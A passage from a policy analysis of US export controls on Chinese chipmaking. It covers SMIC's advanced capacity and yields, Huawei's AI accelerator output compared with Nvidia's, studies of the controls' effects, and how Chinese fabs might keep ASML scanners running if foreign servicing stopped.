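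The goal Tom's Hardware reported implies a starting point of only about 20,000 wafers a month, less than half of what SemiAnalysis and CSIS give for the end of 2025. The last row also suggests that the higher figures may be too high. If SMIC made at most 50,000 wafers at 22 nm and below in 2025, then 45,000 at 7 nm would have left at most 5,000 for the 14 nm and 22 nm lines.

A reasonable range for 2026 is 30,000 to 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below, or 6% to 12% of SMIC's total capacity. The longer-term goal of half a million a month by 2030 is as much as SMIC's entire output today and deserves a good deal of scepticism.

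These figures leave out other companies. SemiAnalysis believes Huawei owns and operates new fabs, and cites reports that their combined output could exceed SMIC's. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to its rival Hua Hong because the government told it to. As production spreads to other companies, estimates of SMIC's capacity will become a poorer guide to China's.

### How many of the chips work

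A wafer count is only half of the answer, since many of the dies on each wafer will be faulty. The simplest model of yield assumes that defects land at random:

Y = exp(−D × A)

Y is the share of dies without a defect, D is the average number of defects per square centimetre, and A is the area of the die. Each of the two dies in the 910C measures about 6.6 cm². At 0.2 defects per cm², a die has 1.32 defects on average, so the yield is exp(−1.32), or about 27%. Halving the defect density to 0.1 per cm² raises the yield to about 52%.

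To get from there to good dies, one needs to know how many fit on the wafer. A common approximation for a 300 mm wafer, with A in mm², is

dies per wafer = 70,686 / A − 942 / √(2A)

The second term subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge, which leaves 81 dies of 6.6 cm². The next table also covers the Ascend 950, whose dies Huawei reduced to about 4 cm², and the Kirin 9030, whose die is 1.4 cm².

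| Defects per cm² | Good 910C dies (of 81) | Good 950 dies (of 143) | Good Kirin 9030 dies (of 449) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42 (52%) | 96 (67%) | 390 (87%) |
| 0.2 | 22 (27%) | 64 (45%) | 339 (76%) |
| 0.4 | 6 (7%) | 29 (20%) | 256 (57%) |

A process can thus be good enough for phones and close to hopeless for large AI chips. For N+3, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicted low yields on dies far larger than a phone chip. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* says that using smaller dies joined by advanced packaging could raise yields to a reasonable level. Huawei has done this, and Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason that the 950's dies are smaller. The table supports this explanation. At 0.2 defects per cm², a wafer of 950 dies contains about 80% more working silicon than a wafer of 910C dies.

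Nobody outside the companies knows SMIC's value of D. Tom's Hardware puts the yield at about 20% for the AI chips SMIC makes for Cambricon, a Chinese rival of Huawei. That would mean 0.24 defects per cm² if the die were as large as the 910C's, or 0.4 if it were as large as the 950's. AEI also mentions yields as low as 20% for SMIC's 5 nm process, and costs 40–50% above TSMC's. Its source is a March 2025 news item, published months before any N+3 phone went on sale, so the yield figure may well be out of date.

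The formula leaves out some factors that raise yield and others that lower it. Defects tend to cluster on a few dies and spare others, so large dies usually do better than the formula predicts. A designer can also include spare cores and sell a chip with some of them switched off. But a die without defects can still run too slowly or use too much power, and an overlay error can ruin a whole wafer. Packaging causes further losses. If 5% of packages fail, Huawei loses the two good dies in each of them, plus the memory beside them.

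### Can China's scanners print millions of AI dies?

In April 2026, AEI instead estimated how much the scanners could print. It started with the roughly 90 immersion scanners that Chinese companies bought in 2024. Each can expose at least 275 wafers an hour, from which AEI calculated a theoretical maximum of 2.4 million passes a year per scanner. A 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and without EUV, a chipmaker has to double or quadruple the dozen or so most critical ones. AEI concluded that these machines alone could support several million 7 nm wafers a year. It judged that China's whole fleet could almost certainly print the 1.6 million logic dies that Huawei was aiming for in 2026.

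The ceiling is far too high for a working fab. At 275 wafers an hour, the scanner would need all 8,760 hours of the year to make 2.4 million passes, leaving no time for maintenance, waiting for wafers or repeating bad exposures.

The number of steps is even less certain. It comes from a 2016 article, published before anyone was making 7 nm chips in volume, and may already include some of the extra exposures. It also treats every step as work for an immersion scanner, although fabs print the coarser layers on cheaper machines. AEI multiplies the exposures for each critical layer, which fits litho-etch more closely than the quadruple patterning found in the Kirin 9030, where much of the additional work is deposition and etching.

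If 12 of the 80 steps each need four exposures, a wafer takes 116 passes. Ninety scanners running at maximum throughput would make 216 million passes a year, enough for about 1.9 million wafers, or 2.7 million if every step needs only one exposure. "Several million" is therefore hard to justify even on AEI's own assumptions.

A harsher test uses the following numbers:

- Each scanner achieves 60% of the ceiling.
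- Only a quarter of the 90 scanners make advanced logic, since memory makers and 28 nm fabs buy the same models.
- Every wafer needs 116 passes.

This leaves about 280,000 wafers a year, or 23,000 a month. If they all carried 910C-sized dies, they would yield about 6 million good dies at 0.2 defects per cm² and 1.6 million at 0.4. So even under these conditions, with the worst yield in the table, a quarter of the scanners bought in one year could be enough to meet Huawei's target. At 0.2 defects per cm², six scanners would be enough.

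AEI's conclusion is sound, then, even though its arithmetic is loose. The target was also easier to meet than it looks. Bloomberg reported the target, and RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* puts it at about 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies across the whole Ascend line. The projection included dies that Huawei already had in its inventory, according to the blog of IEEE ComSoc, an engineers' society, so SMIC didn't have to make them all in 2026.

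The calculation can't show that China will make this many accelerators. It tests one kind of machine and assumes that the etchers, deposition machines and coater/developers keep pace. It also assumes that SMIC would use the wafers for accelerators. At 0.2 defects per cm², a million Ascend 950s, with two dies each, take about 31,000 wafers, roughly as many as ten million Kirin 9030 phone chips. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that SMIC gave Ascend a fairly small share of its capacity because phone chips made better business sense.

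### How many accelerators come out

Estimates of finished AI chips depend mostly on memory supply. An accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the logic dies and feed them data. China had stockpiled foreign HBM before US controls took effect at the end of 2024, and its own production was only beginning.

Patel and colleagues forecast in September 2025 that Huawei would be unable to make even a million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They expected China's main memory maker, CXMT, to supply enough HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. They expected SMIC to have ample capacity by then.

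Epoch AI arrived at a much higher number, 1.5 million units in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It added up what each source of memory could support:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

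The difference comes mainly from the 950PR, which Huawei designed around memory that China can make in quantity. SemiAnalysis had considered slower memory but thought it unsuitable for running leading AI models at scale. Epoch AI's total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units. The mix is less certain than the total, and the number of smuggled stacks is necessarily a guess.

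Epoch AI's figures also allow an estimate of how much of SMIC's capacity the new accelerators use. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s need 2.14 million logic dies, which take 2,800 wafers a month (33,000 a year) at 0.2 defects per cm², or 6,200 a month at 0.4. SMIC has capacity for 30,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, so the accelerators would take between 5% and 21% of it, leaving the rest for phone chips and other customers, including Cambricon.

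## What the controls have done to China's advanced chipmaking

Nobody can directly observe the effect of the controls, because nobody knows how China's chip industry would have developed without them. SMIC might have caught up with TSMC, or it might have fallen behind anyway, as most of TSMC's rivals did. GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker, gave up on 7 nm in 2018, and Taiwan's UMC stopped at 14 nm, although both were free to buy the best machines.

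Other Chinese industries have done very well without controls. Gregory Allen points out in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* that the United States never restricted equipment for making silicon solar cells, and that China now dominates both the cells and the equipment. He uses the example to argue that a few striking cases aren't enough to judge what controls do, and doesn't conclude that controls would have prevented China's dominance.

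Secrecy makes SMIC's progress even harder to judge. China's semiconductor industry association has warned insiders not to disclose technical information to the media or outside consultants, according to the journal American Affairs. If SMIC announces no advances, it may therefore have made none, or it may have kept them secret.

### Other influences on China's output

Stockpiling delays the effect of a control. Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion scanners in 2024, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022, according to McGuire. A fab that installs one of these machines in 2026 raises its output that year, even if it could no longer buy one.

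State money also hides some of the controls' effect. The Big Fund put about $20 billion into the industry in its first phase and $28 billion in a second that began in 2019, according to *Throwing sand in the chips*, a European Commission working paper (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026). A third fund, of $47.5 billion, followed in May 2024, according to CSIS's *Collateral Damage*. China would have spent much of this anyway, since its 2015 plans already called for domestic immersion scanners before 2025 and EUV scanners before 2030. But the third fund came 19 months after the October 2022 controls and may partly be a response to them, so simply subtracting that money wouldn't isolate the controls' effect.

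Huawei's purchases from TSMC inflate the figures for Chinese AI chips. Epoch AI reports that Huawei obtained roughly $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo. Chip output also depends on memory supply. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in late 2024, which raised output in 2025. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026, and a shortage after that would reduce output regardless of how many logic dies SMIC can make.

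Imported AI chips affect demand for Chinese-made ones. In December 2025 the Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. McGuire calculated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. But Nvidia's share of the Chinese market collapsed, and Huawei now expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. American rules are only part of the reason, because China has itself refused some Nvidia chips. Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, as *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) notes.

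### Years behind TSMC

The best evidence that equipment controls have had an effect is SMIC's lag behind TSMC in reaching each generation. In the table, TSMC's dates are for volume production and SMIC's are for the first known products. The last two rows match processes by transistor density, using outside estimates.

| Generation | TSMC | SMIC | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 2011 | 2015 | 4 years |
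| 16/14 nm | 2015 | 2019 | 4 years |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2022 (mining chip), 2023 (phone) | 4–5 years |
| TSMC N6, SMIC N+3 | 2020 | 2025 | 5 years |
| TSMC N5, SMIC N+4 | 2020 | 2028 (forecast) | 8 years |

SMIC reached 7 nm almost on its usual schedule, even though it never received the EUV scanner it had ordered. This is probably because 7 nm chips can be made without EUV, as TSMC did with its first 7 nm process. TSMC used EUV for a few layers of N6 and many more of N5, and SMIC falls further behind at these later processes.

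Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will use N+4 for its Ascend 970 accelerator in late 2028. A phone chip could use the process sooner, so eight years is closer to an upper limit.

The table also gives a rough estimate of how long the controls have delayed SMIC. If SMIC had kept its four-year lag, it would have reached the density of N5 in 2024. On that assumption, the delay is about one year at N6 and up to four years at N5. This probably overstates the effect, since SMIC might have fallen further behind without the controls, as GlobalFoundries and UMC did at these nodes.

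McGuire told Congress that China was two generations behind the leaders in 2019 and three in 2025, judging by the most advanced chips SMIC can make. The gap was five generations at the most advanced node where China can make as many chips as it wants.

The comparison is similar for density. SMIC's N+3 fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as N3P, the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips (113 million compared with 224 million). Density doesn't account for power consumption, and *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that the teardown of Huawei's phone chip also showed a significant efficiency gap.

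Controls on finished chips can't explain any of this, because they don't change what SMIC's machines can print. They may even have helped SMIC by sending it customers who would otherwise have gone to TSMC, giving SMIC's engineers more practice.

### Cost and yield

There is much less evidence on cost. The only public estimates of both cost and yield are dated ones from the American Enterprise Institute for SMIC's 5 nm process. If they were right, low yield would raise the cost of a working die far more than the price of the wafer would. If a wafer cost SMIC 45% more than it cost TSMC, and 20% of SMIC's dies worked compared with 60% of TSMC's, a working SMIC die would cost 1.45 × 60/20, or about 4.4 times as much as TSMC's.

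At least part of this penalty comes from multi-patterning and is therefore an effect of the EUV ban. But some of the penalty may be temporary, because every chipmaker starts a new process with poor yields.

SMIC doesn't seem to be suffering financially. Its revenue rose 36% in the second quarter of 2026 and its net profit nearly tripled to $479 million, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). These results cover the whole company and mostly reflect older chips, but they still suggest that SMIC can pass on high costs, since it told customers to expect "fairer pricing" and most of them stayed. Chip controls also help SMIC recover the costs that equipment controls add, because Chinese designers of AI chips can't take their orders to TSMC and have to pay SMIC's prices.

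### Output compared with Nvidia's

Huawei is catching up with Nvidia in the number of chips but remains far behind in computing power. The figures in the table come from Epoch AI, which measures computing power in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia accelerator that first shipped in 2022.

| | Huawei | Nvidia | Huawei as a share of Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | 18% |
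| Chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 25% |
| H100 equivalents, 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million | 4% |

The upper end of Epoch AI's range for computing power is 6%, fairly close to McGuire's December 2025 forecast that Huawei would reach 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 even on aggressive assumptions. In his aggressive case, Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, which is also Epoch AI's estimate of its actual output. The US Commerce Department had expected 200,000. People who argue that the controls work have therefore tended to underestimate how many chips Huawei would produce, though the TSMC dies account for much of the gap.

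*Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives a lower share of 1–2% for 2026. It counts only what China makes domestically and compares that with the output of all US companies, not just Nvidia. Epoch AI's figures come close to this on a similar basis. They include 1.07 million Ascend 950s, each worth about half an H100, for a total of 540,000 H100 equivalents. The older 910Cs account for another 340,000. Excluding every chip with foreign memory leaves about 500,000 H100 equivalents, or 2.2% of Nvidia's output.

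Epoch AI splits this gap into two factors, counting only the Huawei chips that use Chinese HBM. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which multiplies to a gap of nearly 200 times. In 2028 it has 11 times as much usable HBM and gets 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a gap of about 100 times. On a logarithmic scale, the amount of HBM accounts for roughly four-fifths of the gap in 2026 and half in 2028.

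The memory shortage results partly from the December 2024 ban on selling HBM to China, which is a chip control, and partly from equipment controls, since Chinese memory makers also need restricted machines. The other factor, computing power per gigabyte, depends on Nvidia's designs and on TSMC's denser transistors, and the density advantage reflects equipment controls. Equipment controls therefore explain only part of Huawei's low output today, but they should explain more of it as China makes more memory.

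CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about seven times its level a year earlier, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026). Higher memory prices contributed to the increase.

In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) argue that SMIC's capacity is already a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design. Patel and colleagues had forecast that it would not be the main limit for Huawei, whose accelerators they expected to need at most 20,000 of SMIC's wafers a month. Both may be right, because Huawei is SMIC's most important advanced customer and probably runs out of memory chips first, while smaller designers can't get enough wafers.

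Forecasts for 2027 look less certain than they did. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be 17.5 times as powerful as Huawei's by then, and McGuire's forecast is almost the same. But Huawei has since moved its Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to early 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. If the new chip arrives on time and doubles the performance of the 950, as Huawei plans, Nvidia's best chip would be about 9 times as powerful as Huawei's.

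### What the statistical studies found

No published study appears to isolate the effect of equipment controls on the number of advanced chips China makes. The New York Fed's April 2024 study, which CSIS described as the only prominent one at the time, measures the cost to American companies. Two more recent studies address the question more directly.

Bonnet and colleagues examined monthly exports from the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia between January 2017 and August 2024. They covered 32 product codes for chips, wafers and chipmaking equipment, and left out controls on named companies. Their method compares four changes:

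effect = (T_China − N_China) − (T_elsewhere − N_elsewhere)

T is the change in exports of products that the US controls target, and N is the change in exports of other products. Subtracting N removes anything that affected all semiconductor trade with China, such as a slowdown in the Chinese economy. Subtracting the changes elsewhere removes worldwide trends in the targeted products.

| Exports to China | Estimated effect of US controls |
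|---|---|
| Chips from the US | −22% |
| Equipment from the US | No significant change |
| Equipment from the EU | +139% |
| Equipment from Singapore | +94% |
| Equipment from Japan | +65% |
| Equipment from Taiwan | −38% |

Combined equipment exports from all the other suppliers rose by 66%, or about $11 billion a year. The increase became clear about eight months after the controls took effect. Bonnet and colleagues also found no large or lasting fall in China's share of world chip production.

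The 66% probably overstates how many lost American sales went to competitors, because Chinese fabs were also buying ahead of the Dutch and Japanese controls and ASML was working through its backlog. The paper's estimate falls to 37% when it allows for demand in broader product groups.

The data also record where a machine was shipped from, which is often not where its maker is based. American toolmakers build many machines in Singapore and Malaysia. CSIS found that the three largest American toolmakers' equipment sales in China were 1.1 times US equipment exports to China in 2016 and 3.1 times in 2024. Some of Singapore's increase may be machines made there by American companies.

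The study's most important limitation, which its authors acknowledge, is that it can't distinguish advanced chips from ordinary ones. New 28 nm fabs could quickly raise China's total production while its 7 nm production stayed small. The results are good evidence that American controls alone did not reduce the flow of equipment to China before September 2024, but they show little about SMIC's most advanced lines.

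The other study, *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), looks at how Chinese companies respond when they lose access to American goods. It uses a 2007 US rule on goods with military uses. The government had planned to restrict 77 product categories but dropped 18 of them. The study compares Chinese companies that had imported the restricted products with companies that had imported only products in the 18 dropped categories.

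The restricted companies increased their research spending by 49% and their patent applications by 41%. Their Chinese suppliers filed more than four times as many patents related to the restricted products. But the restricted companies' total imports of the restricted goods fell by 55%, so other countries did not make up for the missing American supplies.

This supports the argument that controls encourage Chinese innovation, but it is weak evidence about lithography. A company with a patent may still be far from building a machine that works in a fab, and most of the products in the 2007 rule were much easier to copy than a scanner. The comparison also isn't quite random, because the government chose the 18 exempt products partly because they had lower military value and were available elsewhere. The response was also concentrated in companies that the state did not own, whereas SMIC's largest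 shareholders are state entities.

### EUV and DUV

The ban on EUV scanners has worked much better than the rules on immersion DUV scanners. SMIC began to fall further behind TSMC at the chip generations where TSMC relied on EUV. China can't easily build its own EUV scanners, since ASML needed 17 years and €6 billion of research to bring EUV to market, according to IAPS.

The DUV rules mainly changed which scanners China bought. Chinese buyers switched from the NXT:2050i and 2100i to the less restricted 1980i. The switch is unusually clear evidence of the rules' effect because the maker and the type of machine stayed the same, and many of the buyers probably did too. The 2050i and 2100i are faster and align patterns more accurately than the 1980i, so SMIC probably lost some output and yield. But the 1980i can still print 7 nm chips with multi-patterning, and SMIC began making the denser N+3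 chips after the restrictions were in place.

American controls on etching, deposition and inspection machines probably had an intermediate effect. A shortage of deposition tools seems to have slowed SMIC's 7 nm expansion for a time. But SMIC South has kept growing with tools from allied countries, even though McGuire describes it as completely cut off from US technology.

### Did the controls work?

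Supporters argue that the controls have kept China behind in both quality and quantity. McGuire describes them as "working—but not well enough", and IAPS calls them "highly effective", with some gaps. Epoch AI concludes that the controls have made it far harder, slower and more expensive for Huawei to compete.

The evidence on density and computing power supports this view, although comparisons with Nvidia overstate the effect of the equipment controls. Much of Nvidia's present advantage comes from memory, and some comes from better design. McGuire describes the gap as rapidly widening, which is true when it is measured as a ratio, because Huawei is improving but Nvidia's performance is growing faster from a higher base. Measured in years, the gap has barely changed, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

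Critics of the controls point to SMIC's 7 nm chip in Huawei's Mate 60 phone. CSIS calls the chip a "legitimate breakthrough" made despite the first Trump administration's efforts to stop SMIC at 10 nm. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds only limited progress towards the controls' goals and concludes that their main effect was to speed up the use of Chinese equipment. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* goes further and says the United States "turbocharged" China's move away from American tools.

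CSIS papers take different positions. Allen's paper argues that China's drive for independence began long before the controls and that no change in US policy would end it. *Balancing the Ledger* describes mixed results, in which China has less access to equipment but American companies have lost market share.

The critics are right by the standard of 2020, because SMIC has gone well past 10 nm. But SMIC reached earlier generations about four years after TSMC and did not match that pace at 5 nm, which suggests the controls did not fail altogether. The critics also argue that such gaps don't last, and *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* finds little current or historical evidence that a performance gap created by export controls would persist for long. That may prove true, but China has now gone without EUV for seven years. The gap could still end if Chinese toolmakers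 grow fast enough.

Other analysts argue that the controls work when they cover all of China, but that restricted equipment still gets through when they cover only named companies. CNAS contrasts the "remarkably successful" ban on EUV with the looser rules on immersion scanners. Allen, writing for CSIS, similarly warns that half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls and few of the benefits.

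The orders for ASML's scanners fit this argument best. But Bonnet and colleagues studied only US controls that applied to all of China, and Chinese fabs got around those too by buying from Europe and Japan. Only ASML makes EUV scanners, so a single government could stop every sale. A countrywide control therefore seems to work when it covers every supplier and leaves no older model that can do the same job. The DUV rules covered the suppliers reasonably well but left ASML's older 1980i available.

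### How much output depends on foreign servicing

Almost all of China's remaining advanced production depends on foreign scanners. ASML accounts for 90% of immersion scanner shipments, according to the American Enterprise Institute, and Japan's Nikon makes most of the rest. Chinese scanners are only beginning to enter production. It is much harder to estimate how many advanced chips SMIC could still make if the foreign engineers left.

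Experts disagree about how well China's DUV machines would run without ASML's servicing. McGuire told Congress that China "likely could not continue to operate" them. CNAS expects that they would degrade significantly within a year, while ASML's Christophe Fouquet says Chinese fabs could keep running. All three are arguing for a policy, and none has published repair data.

Slower repairs or missing parts would reduce the output of the illustrative scanner described earlier by roughly 9% to 26%. If, in the worse of those cases, the average overlay error also drifted by 2 nm on ten critical layers, the number of good chips would fall by about 40%. With a 3 nm drift, it would fall by about 70%.

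SMIC's American machines are the closest precedent for what would happen if ASML stopped servicing its equipment there. Their makers stopped servicing them at advanced fabs in October 2022, and SMIC still expanded its 7 nm production and introduced N+3. Chinese technicians and independent suppliers must have kept enough of those machines working. SMIC may have more trouble with ASML's equipment, because a scanner is harder to maintain than an etcher and SMIC could replace some American machines with Japanese ones.

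A reasonable guess is that SMIC would lose between a tenth and two-fifths of its advanced output within about a year if foreign servicing stopped, but the true figure could easily fall outside that range. The loss of AI chips could be smaller, because Huawei's new accelerators need at most about a fifth of SMIC's advanced capacity and SMIC could cut phone chips first.

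## What would happen if servicing stopped

In December 2025, CNAS made the firmest public prediction about a servicing ban. It argued that China's immersion scanners would degrade significantly "in just a year" without ASML's regular maintenance.

The evidence for this is thin. CNAS took its six-month maintenance interval from one unnamed expert, and AEI repeated the figure in 2026 with CNAS as its only source. ChinaTalk mentions "some experts" who expect the machines to stop working within a year, but gives no names or data.

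Even if the service interval is right, it only specifies when a job is due, not what happens if the job is late or someone other than ASML does it. CNAS bases its prediction on the interval by assuming that only ASML can do the work. If Chinese engineers can do most of it with parts from elsewhere, the fleet could decline much more slowly than CNAS predicts.

### Who would repair the machines

A ban would remove ASML from China's fabs, but most of its employees there would stay in the country. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, confirmed in a July 2024 earnings call that the company had employees inside Chinese customers' fabs, according to TrendForce. Because ASML hires locally, ChinaTalk expects many of these engineers to keep fixing the same machines for a new employer, at higher pay.

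The law would do little to stop engineers from moving to SMIC. An ASML job advertisement that ChinaTalk quotes warns applicants that the post involves technology controlled under US export rules, so an engineer who took knowledge of that technology to SMIC might well break those rules. But the US and Dutch governments have few ways to punish a Chinese citizen who changes jobs in Shanghai.

Huawei has already shown how such a transfer can work. It hired hundreds of engineers with experience at TSMC, Intel, Applied Materials and KLA and sent them to help its manufacturing partners, according to Nikkei Asia's *Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess*. The engineers sit in on the chipmakers' technical meetings and work on production problems. ASML isn't among the former employers listed, perhaps because SMIC could still get help directly from ASML.

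A former ASML engineer would be less useful than a current one. Domino Theory, a news site, notes that ASML has the tools and proprietary knowledge needed to service its scanners. Someone who left the company would lose access to its diagnostic software, its calibration equipment and the specialists it flies in from the Netherlands for unusual faults. CNAS adds that China has few high-end lithography engineers, so assigning them to maintain old ASML scanners leaves fewer to work on Chinese machines.

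These limits matter most for rare and difficult repairs. Local engineers could probably take over most routine work within weeks, because many already do it.

### Where the parts would come from

ChinaTalk expects parts to be a bigger problem than labour, but acknowledges that nobody knows what would happen. Chinese fabs could draw on four sources.

The first is a stockpile of spare parts. Fabs have known since at least the spring of 2024 that Washington wanted the servicing to end, so they have had more than two years to buy spares. Nobody outside the companies knows how many they hold. ASML also keeps parts near its customers, but a ban would presumably stop it from supplying them.

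Fabs could also take parts from idle machines, including any scanners still in storage. They would lose a working scanner each time, unless the donor already had a different fault.

Unauthorised suppliers are common in the industry. ChinaTalk describes how someone leaks a part's design to such a company, which then sells copies. Copying works better for pumps and seals than for parts a supplier has to polish, align or calibrate to a few nanometres.

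Finally, Chinese companies could develop replacements openly. Beijing RSLaser makes the type of light source that scanners use, and ChinaTalk suggests its products could replace Cymer's and Gigaphoton's. It is hard to find public evidence on how long its lasers last or whether any of them runs inside an ASML scanner. A substitute laser would need to match the original's narrow band of wavelengths and steady pulses, and exchange signals with ASML's control software.

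SMIC's 7 nm output has kept growing, which is some indirect evidence that the company can already get laser parts without help from the United States. A busy scanner wears out a laser chamber in less than two years, and BIS normally refuses licences to send American chambers to advanced fabs. The American restriction alone has not stopped SMIC's scanners, perhaps because some of them use Gigaphoton's Japanese lasers, or because SMIC got American chambers from a stockpile, the grey market or its older fabs.

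Some parts have no known substitute. Only Carl Zeiss SMT makes the lenses, but a lens can last many years, so few fabs would need a new one soon. The more pressing worries are the wafer stages, the sensors that track their position, and the nozzle assembly that holds the water under the lens. Chinese scanners have their own stages and lenses, but these would not fit an ASML machine. A fab also could not easily replace ASML's software or each stage's calibration data.

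### Fujian Jinhua, 2018

China has lost foreign service engineers before, most dramatically at Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed memory company in south-eastern China. The US put Jinhua on the Entity List on 30 October 2018. The Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd (Jinhua)* (2018) justified the listing on the grounds that Jinhua was close to finishing a large memory plant, probably with American technology. The Justice Department also accused the company of stealing trade secrets from the American chipmaker Micron, but a US judge acquitted it in 2024.

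Jinhua had about 1,000 staff, a $6 billion plant and a pilot line making 5,000 wafers a month. It was within months of starting full production, with a target of 60,000 wafers a month. Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* (2018) reports that Applied Materials' staff packed up on the day of the ban, KLA and Lam recalled their engineers, and ASML pulled out within days, abandoning its work on a second production line. Some of the suppliers' staff left so fast that Jinhua's employees didn't know until they had gone.

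Besides its service engineers, Jinhua lost the help of its Taiwanese partner UMC, which was developing the manufacturing process and suspended the work on 31 October. Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban* reported that more than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers UMC had sent later went home, and that production would halt by March 2019 because Jinhua was running out of imported materials. Lu's *Blacklisted Chinese DRAM maker reportedly producing for Huawei*, citing Nikkei Asia, reported that four years after the ban, Huawei engineers were arriving to help restart the plant and convert it to logic chips.

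So a withdrawal of this kind can stop a fab for years. But neither account of the shutdown lists worn-out machines as a cause. Jinhua had an unfinished process, no partner to finish it and a shrinking supply of materials, and five months is too short for a scanner to wear out. SMIC has run its own 7 nm processes for years and would keep its materials unless a ban covered those too. The case resembles SMIC's mainly in that ASML pulled out of a Chinese fab and left its machines behind.

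### YMTC and the withdrawals of October 2022

Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's main maker of flash memory, is a better comparison because it was already in volume production when its suppliers left. In the week the new US rules took effect in October 2022, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam had begun pulling out staff or were preparing to, according to TTNews' *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory*. SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker* reports that KLA and Lam withdrew dozens of support staff and paused machine upgrades.

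Many observers expected serious trouble. TrendForce's *If U.S. Intensifies Sanctions, Yangtze Memory’s Efforts at Tech Catch Up* (2022) warned that Yangtze Memory (YMTC) might fail to catch up with its rivals, and noted that core employees with US citizenship had resigned. According to ijiwei, a Chinese chip news site, TrendForce also thought YMTC would find it extremely hard to raise the yield of its 128-layer and 232-layer chips.

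YMTC did run short of parts. In June 2023, eight months after the engineers left, its chairman, Chen Nanxiang, said that suppliers should buy back equipment and components the company could no longer use, according to SupplyChainBrain. That year YMTC was also working urgently with Chinese toolmakers on replacements for crucial parts in its Lam machines, the South China Morning Post reported. These parts included electrostatic chucks, which hold the wafer in place during etching and deposition.

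But YMTC kept operating. By September 2024 it had moved major production steps to machines from the Chinese suppliers AMEC, Naura and Piotech, according to TechNode (2024). It still relied on some key tools from ASML and Lam, so at least some of the Lam machines must have been running two years after Lam's engineers left. In May 2026 two leading Chinese brokerages were preparing its parent company for a stock market listing, according to Global Times' *Two memory chipmakers push ahead with IPOs* (2026). By November the company was booming, according to Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026). High memory prices explain part of the boom, and YMTC's yields aren't public, so the loss of service may still be causing it to waste wafers.

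The YMTC case is weaker evidence about scanners. An industry expert told ijiwei that YMTC wasn't short of lithography machines, because it had bought several before the restrictions, and that its trouble was with etching tools from suppliers such as Lam. China already had competent makers of etchers and deposition machines, who could copy parts or replace the whole machine. Dutch engineers were still allowed to service many of the scanners in China, and YMTC never had to manage without ASML.

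The same limit applies to SMIC's own American machines. SMIC used some of them to make the chip in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, which went on sale about ten months after the two companies that made the machines began withdrawing staff from China, according to Fortune (2024). But ASML's Dutch engineers could stay in China.

These cases suggest that an established fab can survive losing service on most of its machines, with perhaps a year or two of disruption. None of them shows what happens when a company has to maintain its immersion scanners on its own.

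### How long the parts would last

As a simple model, suppose China has 350 scanners, close to the 343 that Chiu (2026) gives in *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions*, and each needs one irreplaceable module every five years. The fleet then uses 70 modules a year, so a stock of 140 lasts two years.

After that, a scanner that breaks down stays down unless engineers can take the part it needs from another machine. That machine can also be broken, as long as it has a different fault. Suppose four kinds of module are available only from other scanners, and all four fail equally often. When four scanners have four different faults, engineers can strip one to repair the other three, so the fleet loses one machine for every four failures.

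In symbols:

T = S / (f × N)

scanners running after t years = N × exp(−f × (t − T) / k)

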